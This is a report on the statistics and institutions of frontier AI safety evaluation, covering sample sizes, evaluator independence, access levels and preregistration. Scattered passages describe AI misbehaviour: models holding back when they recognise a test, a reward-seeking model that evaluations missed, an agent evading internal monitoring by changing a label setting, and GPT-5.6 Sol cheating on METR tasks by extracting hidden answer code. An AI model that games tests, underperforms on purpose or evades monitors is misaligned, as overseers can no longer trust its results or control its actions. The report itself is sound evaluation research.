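The number of trials should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur defines L as the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected loss when the odds that it is dangerous are below 1 to L. Those odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the result's likelihood ratio, so a clean result justifies release if its ratio is below 1/(L × prior odds).

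If a mistaken release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 1, release is justified only if the test result is at most 1/100 as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The same reasoning underlies the standards of proof that courts use. If both mistakes are equally bad, the standard is the balance of probabilities. If wrongly fining a company is nine times as bad as failing to fine one that broke the law, a regulator needs odds of at least 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, that the company broke the law before fining it.

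For the trials themselves, Kaur compares a dangerous model, which has harm rate p, with an acceptable one that has half that rate. The likelihood ratio for n clean trials is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n, which gives these sample sizes:

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean trials for a false-certification chance below 5% | Clean trials for a ratio of 1/10 | Clean trials for a ratio of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
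| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The numbers in the second column are much smaller because they are calculated from the dangerous model alone. With 299 trials, a dangerous model with a 1% harm rate has a 5% chance of a clean record, but an acceptable model with a 0.5% rate has only a 22% chance. A clean record is therefore only about 4.5 times as likely for the acceptable model as for the dangerous one.

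The rarity of the harm affects the sample size much more than the stakes do. A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many trials, whereas raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number, from 915 to about 1,830 at a harm rate of 1%. Prior evidence can nearly halve the number of trials. If the odds of danger are 1 to 9 before the test, 478 clean trials are enough for L = 100.

The number of trials also depends on the acceptable harm rate, which Kaur sets at half the dangerous rate because developers most often claim a 50% improvement. A regulator may choose a different rate. If the acceptable rate is a tenth of the dangerous one, the number of trials falls from 9,204 to about 5,100.

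The bigger practical problem with requiring a clean record is that almost every acceptable model would fail. A model with an acceptable harm rate of 0.5% would get through 915 trials without a harmful answer only about 1% of the time. A regulator who tolerates some harmful answers should therefore plan a larger test and calculate the ratio for however many harmful answers occur. In 4,000 trials, for instance, 20 harmful answers would be almost 500 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is stronger evidence for the acceptable rate than 915 clean trials.

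### When one failure outweighs a clean record

Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean record with that from one harmful answer, measuring both in bits. One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at a harm rate of about 0.13%, and the harmful answer is stronger below that rate. At 0.01%, the harmful answer provides 0.96 bits and the clean record only 0.04, because even a dangerous model would usually answer all 520 prompts without harm.

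When a dangerous model's harm rate is above 0.13%, the clean record provides more evidence than a single harmful answer, and Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. At a harm rate of 1%, the clean record provides 3.78 bits and the single harmful answer 2.77. This comparison can mislead, because both results favour the acceptable model at that rate. A dangerous model would give about five harmful answers in 520, so finding only one suggests the model is acceptable. Kaur acknowledges that a single harmful answer stops being evidence of danger at about 0.27%. A clean record therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the harm rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

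These figures concern how often a model causes harm. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, a clean record has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A reproduced failure has a ratio of 1 divided by the chance that the procedure would report the failure by mistake.

### Why a high attack success rate can prove little

How much a red-team campaign proves depends on its discrimination, the difference between its success rates against dangerous models and against acceptable ones. If a campaign nearly always succeeds against both, a single failure is weak evidence about which kind of model was tested.

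Kaur writes q₁ for the first rate and q₀ for the second. A campaign that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). The values below are illustrations, not measurements of real campaigns:

| Success against dangerous models (q₁) | Success against acceptable models (q₀) | Ratio if the campaign finds nothing | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1/9 | 3.17 bits |
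| 90% | 85% | 2/3 | 0.58 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | None |

All three campaigns have the same success rate against dangerous models. One null result from the first is about as strong evidence as 4,400 prompts without a failure on a benchmark where dangerous models fail 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%. The second might have a loose scoring rule, such as one that counts any answer mentioning a toxic chemical as a failure, so almost every model would fail, including harmless ones. Tightening the scoring rule would improve this test much more than repeating it.

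Medical researchers have to ask about discrimination too. When a study reports that a drug caused no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Evaluators can measure q₁ by running the procedure on a positive control enough times to get a reliable figure. If nine out of ten runs give a positive result, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 60%. With q₀ at 10%, the ratio for a null result would then be 4/9 instead of 1/9. The measured q₁ may also be too high for the new model if that model recognises the test and holds back. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. An evaluator who can't find one can use the highest plausible value of q₀, which makes the null result count for less.

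The easiest mistake is to count prompts as trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the answer to the last, has run only one trial. To run a second, someone has to start afresh without knowing what the first expert learned. The thirty red teamers proposed earlier, with eight hours each, would therefore provide thirty trials, however many prompts they sent. If all of them failed, the evaluator could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of similar attackers would succeed.

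### When trials are not independent

The formulas above assume that trials are independent. Benchmarks often violate this assumption because their designers write a limited number of requests and then reword them. In the extreme case, a model treats every rewording of a request alike, so 1,000 prompts made from 100 requests are only 100 trials. A model that fails on 1% of requests would then show no failures 37% of the time, whereas with 1,000 independent prompts it would almost always fail at least once.

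Real benchmarks usually fall between these extremes, and statisticians measure where they fall using the design effect, which Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. The design effect is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if every trial were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of trials in each cluster, such as the rewordings of one request, and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. With ten rewordings of each request and ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts give about the same precision as 526 independent ones. With 25 rewordings and the same ρ, they give about the same precision as 294.

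The loss can be much larger in practice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) analyses 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The same 350 prompts recur across models and settings, so the responses are worth only about 1,700 independent ones, and the published margins of error are less than half as wide as they should be. The main findings still held in a reanalysis by prompt. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, the design effect is about 40, which raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. None of the four closest comparisons between leading models is then statistically significant.

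Several answers to one prompt form a cluster too. In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported sampling five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts. In four cases, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. According to Kaur, four of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful ones among the 1,640. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between four and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur adds that one flagged prompt produced harmful responses in about half of its samples, so the five responses to a prompt weren't independent.

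The standard remedy is to calculate one score per question and count each question as one trial. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, takes this rule from the statistician Evan Miller. It also warns that the usual corrections for clustering become unreliable with fewer than about 50 clusters. Rewordings of a question belong in the same cluster as the original, so a test can have far fewer clusters than prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the 195 listed prompts form 75 clusters.

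More samples per question still help with some claims. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Repeating the same questions gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on the benchmark, but estimating the wider accuracy precisely also requires new questions. Anthropic reports about 4,100 simulated sessions in one honesty test of Claude Sonnet 5.5. If each session were an independent trial, a kind of misconduct that never appeared would have a rate below about 0.07%. If the sessions came from 100 scenarios with ρ of 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 456 independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 0.7%.

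### How large current benchmarks are

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none has enough at 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would complete AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, without a harmful response 59% of the time. Even on the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions, it would do so 12% of the time.

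Comparing two models takes more data than setting an upper limit for one. Kaur calculated each suite's chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% (its statistical power). The results ranged from 15% to 59%. Reaching the conventional 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer that runs a few hundred prompts on two models and finds no significant difference has learned very little about which is safer.

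The audit takes only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the other inputs to its calculation, so it doesn't measure the suites' quality. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too often, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice quiz. Neither is designed to elicit harmful answers, but Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support similar claims about safety. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, so the suites probably provide less evidence than their size suggests.

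### Whether the calculations hold for real models

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits. Anyone can check the sample sizes with a calculator, but the assumptions behind them need more scrutiny.

The harm rates are the weakest input. Nobody has measured how often a frontier model would help with a biological attack, and Kaur doesn't claim to know the rate, which depends on the attacker, the prompts and the scoring rule as well as the model. An evaluator can calculate the sample size for several rates and ask the regulator which rate would be intolerable. The regulator can decide that from the harm each rate would cause, without measuring the actual rate. At a rate of 0.01%, for example, a million requests of that kind would produce about 100 harmful answers.

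Kaur keeps L at 100 for every harm rate. But if each harmful answer does the same damage, a model that gives them a tenth as often does a tenth of the damage, so L should fall to 10. This halves the sample size needed at a harm rate of 0.1%, from 9,204 to 4,602, which is still more than any of the eight suites contains.

Kaur concludes that when harm is rare enough, no benchmark of feasible size can provide much evidence of safety. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean record can't halve the odds of danger if the harm rate is below about 0.0014%. This conclusion assumes that evaluators run the model repeatedly and count failures, but other methods estimate rare events more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. Researchers draw answers from a source that gives harmful ones far more often than the real model, then weight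 each by how much less probable it is under the real model. If 10% of the drawn answers are harmful and each is 1,000 times less probable under the real model, the estimated harm rate is 0.01%, and a few hundred samples may be enough to estimate it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a related method that samples from the model's internal states.

These methods could make it practical to measure some rare harms, although an evaluator would need much more access than a benchmark requires. They work best for the prompts the evaluator already has. *Estimating Tail Risks* also extrapolates to unseen prompts, but that works only if those prompts resemble the ones in the test.

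Every calculation in this section assumes that the benchmark represents real requests, and a larger sample can't make that true. Suppose 2% of real requests are of a kind that the benchmark leaves out, and the model answers half of those harmfully. Its harm rate in use is 1%, yet it could pass a million benchmark prompts without failing. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary users, and attackers' requests may look more like the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, and thinks that building one should take priority over making the benchmarks bigger.

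## Choosing evaluators who are competent and independent

Anyone who relies on someone else's test of a model has to ask whether the evaluator can apply the method, is free to report the findings, and has enough access to the model to find anything. Evaluators often meet some of these conditions but not others. A university group may be skilled and free to publish but able to test only the version sold to the public. The developer's own staff can have full access to the model, but their employer decides what they publish.

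An evaluator from outside the company isn't necessarily independent. People commonly call any outside evaluation "third-party", but *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses that term only for evaluation by people with no tie to the developer, and calls evaluation by people the developer has hired "second-party".

### Checking that evaluators can do the work

Testing laboratories usually show their competence through accreditation. An accreditation body checks a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The body's assessors examine staff training, methods, equipment and records, and watch staff work. Accreditation covers only named tests, so a laboratory may be accredited to test blood alcohol but not fibres.

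AI evaluators have no equivalent. Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify them exist, which leaves the new state schemes for designating evaluators with little basis for their decisions. Kalkar and colleagues would keep the narrow scope, so that a body approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess hacking skills. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialties. Some of the criteria could come from the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which draws on the work of the network's ten members.

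Accreditation shows that a laboratory is well run, but not how often it gets the right answer. Laboratories take proficiency tests to measure that. A provider sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results with the known correct answers. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets requirements for these providers, including competence and impartiality.

In an AI version, the provider might prepare 20 models and train a hidden skill or an unwanted behavior into ten of them. Each evaluator would get the same access and two weeks to report which models had the fault. Suppose one team finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags one of the clean models. When this team finds nothing in a new model, the likelihood ratio for the fault is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The test therefore gives a regulator the detection and false-positive rates needed to interpret a null result, although with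 only ten faulty models the true detection rate could be as low as about 50%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones.

Evaluators could fail such a test badly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it.

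Kalkar and colleagues also want some test cases hidden in evaluators' routine work, as PCAST recommended for forensic examiners. A whole model would be difficult to hide, because evaluators see few new models a year and would probably hear about a real one, but transcripts are much easier. If an evaluator has to read 2,000 transcripts, a colleague can slip in 40 that contain known misconduct and count how many she catches.

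### How context sways experts

Competent people can still see what they expect to see. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, has studied this in forensic experts for two decades. In an experiment he published with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron in 2006, five experienced fingerprint examiners each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague falsely told each of them that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid bombings, and asked them to ignore that and judge only the prints. Three now said that the prints came from different people, one could not decide, and only one still called them a match.

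The experiment had only five examiners and no comparison group who looked at their old cases again without the story. Some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, but that is unlikely to explain why four of the five examiners changed their judgments.

AI evaluators usually know much more than a fingerprint examiner needs to. They know which company made the model, what its last system card reported, and often what their own colleagues hope to find. Forensic laboratories have two main safeguards against this kind of influence:

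- They withhold irrelevant information. A case manager reads the whole file and gives the examiner only what the examination requires. In an AI evaluation, a coordinator could remove the model's name and the developer's own scores before anyone marks the transcripts.
- They record judgements in sequence. The examiner writes down what she sees in the crime-scene print before she looks at the suspect's, and notes any later change. An AI evaluator could likewise write down her verdict on a set of transcripts before reading the developer's verdict or another team's.

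Both safeguards conflict with giving evaluators deep access, yet evaluators find more when they know how a developer's systems work. A team can handle this by having some members talk to the developer's staff and look for weaknesses, while others mark the results without having heard those conversations.

Blind marking can't correct bias in the choice of what to test. Kalkar and colleagues, citing Dror's later work, note that bias also affects which evidence experts pursue. They report that many AI evaluators share social circles and schools of thought with developers' staff, a situation one group of researchers calls a "monoculture". A regulator that hires two evaluators should therefore prefer a second team with a different background, even if it is slightly less expert.

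### Who pays and who selects

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them. The developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers fund evaluators that test their models. The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss other ties.

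Kalkar and colleagues compare this market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on the top ratings given to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities then collapsed.

Shopping around for evaluators can produce misleading evidence even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an evaluator gives a clean report to 30% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for danger. If the developer hires three such evaluators and publishes only the best report, a dangerous model gets at least one clean report 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a safe model almost always does. The likelihood ratio for a published clean report is therefore about 2/3, which is very weak evidence of safety. Regulators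 should require developers to disclose every evaluation they commission before it starts.

Kalkar and colleagues would go further and stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. This needs a law, because a voluntary fund depends on the companies' goodwill. American drug companies already pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid evaluators to sell advice to companies they evaluate. US law has similarly restricted financial auditors since 2002.

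Changing who pays wouldn't remove all of a developer's influence, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's invitation, and the developer can also decide what the evaluation is for. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims and add expertise, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria instead of only validating the company's approach. This is better for a regulator, which may have questions the developer would rather not ask.

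Evaluators have interests too. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that alarming discoveries are well received by the media, by founders and on social media, which encourages evaluators to run dramatic tests of capability. He would separate the firms that run evaluations from the people who campaign for more of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* illustrates the overlap, since its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could gain work if audits became compulsory. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but a regulator should check an alarming finding as carefully as a reassuring one.

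### Recusal and freedom to publish

The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group of evaluators, and its AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The standard requires people to recuse themselves if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company under evaluation. This rule is clear and easy to check, but it doesn't cover some strong incentives, such as the hope of a job at the company or of another contract. US law addresses the job incentive for certain senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

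The Forum has since set out conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues write that, under these conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the outcome. They consider it impractical to exclude everyone with a past connection to a developer, because so few people have the expertise.

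An evaluator's editorial control does little good if the developer can delete the findings. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, the agreement allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information beyond a description of the engagement's scope and terms, though the evaluators explained how significant the redactions were. For another METR report, on risks at four developers, the companies had no right to approve publication, but METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

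Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a narrower right, under which a developer could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a great deal, since disclosing almost any serious flaw might reduce the company's sales. As a useful check, Charnock, Williams and colleagues add that the evaluator should state whether the redactions affect the report's conclusions.

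They also discuss exit clauses, which let a developer block publication altogether as long as the public learns that the evaluation took place. Such a clause may persuade a reluctant company to take part, but for a regulator it has the same effect as letting the company shop around for an evaluator, because the published reports will tend to be favourable.

### What outside evaluators get to see

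Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
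| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: they see all the internal activity and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues believe AL1 matches what the Code calls best practice, AL2 the state of the art and AL3 more innovative methods. This is their interpretation, not the Commission's. AEF-1 instead requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This requirement is vaguer but more sensible, because the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being evaluated.

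Developers give outside evaluators anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in the harness and rerun the tests. O'Brien writes that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

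Developers have reasons to limit access, since someone who can retrain a model or inspect its safeguards could leak or misuse what they learn. Technical measures may reduce this risk. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of evaluations in cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). In principle, such an environment can run a test without revealing the model's weights to the evaluator or the test questions to the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues caution that such privacy tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

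### Evaluators inside the developer

Developers can also protect secrets by using embedded evaluators, who work in the developer's offices, usually on its computers, with access like an employee's. METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. The monitoring covered only activity labeled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, and an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting that controlled the label. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a test of the finished model would almost certainly have missed it.

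METR and Redwood Research's visit to OpenAI that summer was less satisfactory. It was planned for two days but took six because the evaluators needed to clarify questions and fill gaps. Even then, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment, which led to Apollo Research's audit and the dispute over what access Apollo had received.

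Resident inspectors are normal in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every power plant, and an American slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present. But those inspectors have a legal right to be there, while embedded AI evaluators need the developer's permission. If the developer refuses a request, the evaluators can complain, publish what they are allowed to, or leave. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that the developer explain any refusal, and that unresolved concerns go to its board and, in the most serious cases, to a government body. METR's public report on Anthropic describes no formal route of this kind.

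Evaluators also develop loyalties to a developer during long stays. Rotating them reduces the risk, but each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and there are few people to rotate. An easier safeguard is to have colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings periodically. Kalkar and colleagues worry more broadly that embedded evaluators will answer developers' questions and neglect those of the hospitals, employers and agencies that use the models. A regulator can reduce that risk by setting some of the questions itself.

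### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared twelve days after Amodei's commitment, and its title is a fair warning. An evaluator with a desk, a laptop and the model's weights can still produce nothing a regulator can use if it lacks a clear claim to test, a positive control or enough time. The evaluators at OpenAI already had more transcripts than they could read, so more would not have helped them.

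The opposing case is that evaluators with shallow access can't produce good evidence of safety, however well they work. Suppose evaluators who can retrain a model detect a dangerous skill 90% of the time, while those who can only send prompts to the public version detect it 15% of the time, because the safeguards hide it. Both groups raise false alarms about 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the skill after finding nothing is then about 1/10 for the first group and 9/10 for the second. A regulator who began at even odds would still put the probability that the model has the skill at 47% after the second group found nothing.

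Both arguments are right, because deep access makes a strong null result possible and competent work produces it. How much access an evaluator needs also depends on the claim. A harmful answer from the public version is good evidence even if the evaluator had no deeper access. The public version is also the right thing to test if the claim is that ordinary customers can't get past the safeguards. But a null result from shallow access is nearly worthless when the claim concerns the model's underlying abilities, its behaviour inside the company, or a release of its weights.

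Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence the audits justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
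- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. They propose it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 demands more again, and is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

No audit available today can rule out that a developer is deceiving its auditors in some important way. A regulator can partly compensate by getting the same fact from separate sources, such as by comparing a developer's account of its monitoring with the logs and with interviews of the engineers who run it.

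Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators who lack sufficient access to be able to report insufficient evidence as a valid result, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. This works only if the regulator has already decided that the developer bears the burden of persuasion.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. It counted 1,120 findings and classified 211 as adverse results about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

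The 86% figure suggests that outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has fixed a problem. It doesn't show that developers ignored those findings, because a response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. Companies may fix flaws quietly, since announcing a fix reveals the flaw and can invite a lawsuit. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic acted quickly on some of METR's serious findings in March.

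The paper documents some uptake in government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. It recommends formal duties to respond to findings, fix problems and verify the fixes, like those in the food, drug and finance industries. Stephen Casper co-wrote this paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* and both papers led by Charnock, so these sources are less independent of one another than they may look.

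Requiring developers to respond to serious findings would add little work compared with an evaluation. The developer could have 30 days to tell the regulator whether it accepts each finding, what it has changed and how the evaluator can check. If details of the fix would help attackers, the developer could leave them out of the public version. The evaluator would then repeat the original test and add new cases to check whether the developer had patched only the reported example.

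## Fixing the procedure and keeping the record

An evaluator can check a developer's fix by repeating the original test only if someone recorded exactly what that test was. Regulators, courts and rival teams need the same record to check the result itself. Three terms describe how far a result has been checked:

- Repeatability means that the same team gets a consistent result when it runs the same procedure again.
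- Reproducibility means that another team, following the reported procedure, gets a consistent result.
- Replication means testing the same claim again in a new way, for instance with new cases.

Some fields swap the meanings of the last two terms. In the water-plant example, the original team would check repeatability by running its 200 conversations again. Another team would check reproducibility by running them with the original scripts and scoring rule. To replicate the finding, that team would write its own scenarios and use its own judge.

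Repeating or reproducing a test can reveal mistakes in running it and chance results, but not a flaw in its design. If the original judge wrongly flags many harmless answers, every team that uses it will get the same inflated rate of harmful answers. Replication with a different judge could expose the problem.

Results can be consistent without being identical. Suppose experts confirmed 31 harmful answers in the first 200 conversations and 22 in the next 200. The model might not have changed, since an unchanged model would produce a gap at least that large by chance about 18% of the time. The team should state beforehand how big a gap would count as a failure to reproduce the result.

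NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) includes a specified, repeatable procedure in its definition of testing. But when NIST asked for comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

### What to fix before the run

The table shows what a plan for a hacking test might contain. The entries are invented.

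| Item | Example entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model gets administrator access to the test network in more than half of runs, without human help | The team picks whichever claim the results support |
| Model version | One dated version, with cyber safeguards off | The developer updates the model partway through, and the score mixes two models |
| Harness | One version of the code, with listed tools, memory and reasoning effort | Better software looks like a better model |
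| Elicitation budget | Two engineers for five days, using practice networks only | A low score may only reflect low effort |
| Number of runs | 20 runs of up to 100 million tokens each | The sample is too small to support the claim |
| Scoring rule | The model must obtain the password hash by attacking the network, not the scoring software | The team settles doubtful cases after seeing which answer it prefers |
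| Exclusions | Runs cut short by an infrastructure fault, as judged by someone who hasn't seen the scores | The team excludes inconvenient results as faults |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 20 valid runs, whatever they show | The team stops when the result looks good |

A model that misbehaves in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of getting through 20 runs without misbehaving. If the team finds a reason to start again after a bad run, and allows itself three attempts, the chance of a clean set rises to 74%. A report that mentions only the last set would greatly overstate the evidence.

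Preregistration means committing to such a plan before collecting data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It wants evaluators to write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model. Drafting the report early forces a team to decide what it would conclude from each possible result. It also helps teams with little time, such as SecureBio, which had four days, because they can do most of the planning before they get access to the model.

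The team needs a way to prove that it wrote the plan before the evaluation. It can deposit the plan with the regulator or, if the plan is sensitive, publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. If the team reveals the plan later, anyone can calculate its hash and check that it matches the published one.

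A team that preregisters a test can still change its plan when something unexpected happens, as long as it dates and explains each change. Preregistration doesn't make a bad test valid, and it doesn't prevent selective reporting if a developer can register ten tests and publish one. A regulator should therefore require a result for every registered test, or an explanation of why there is none.

### How the harness changed Astra's score

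ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, only the notes that the model saves carry over between requests. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to see how well each model does with its provider's own tools.

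The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels with each harness. The 62.7% with the Standard harness came from the "max" level, and the 99.9% with the Provider Adapter came from the "high" level, where the Standard score was only 54.8%. The Provider Adapter score never fell below 96.7%, but a team that ran only one level with the Standard harness could have reported a score as low as 17.5% or as high as 62.7%. More effort didn't always raise the Standard score, which was higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort.

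People compared Astra unfairly with an older model because they confused the harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it also published the comparison. Those figures made Astra's score look 13 times as high as Sol's, but on the Standard harness it was about eight times as high.

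The right harness depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to rank models needs the same harness for all of them, while one worried about what attackers can do needs the best harness that attackers are likely to have. The plan should name the harness whose results will be used to judge the claim, and the team can report results from the others as extra information.

### How the treatment of cheating changed Sol's time horizon

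METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

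METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are a fair sample |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported | Cheating shows the same ability as solving the task |

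The interval is so wide because leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, whether Sol needed them would depend on how runs with cheating were counted.

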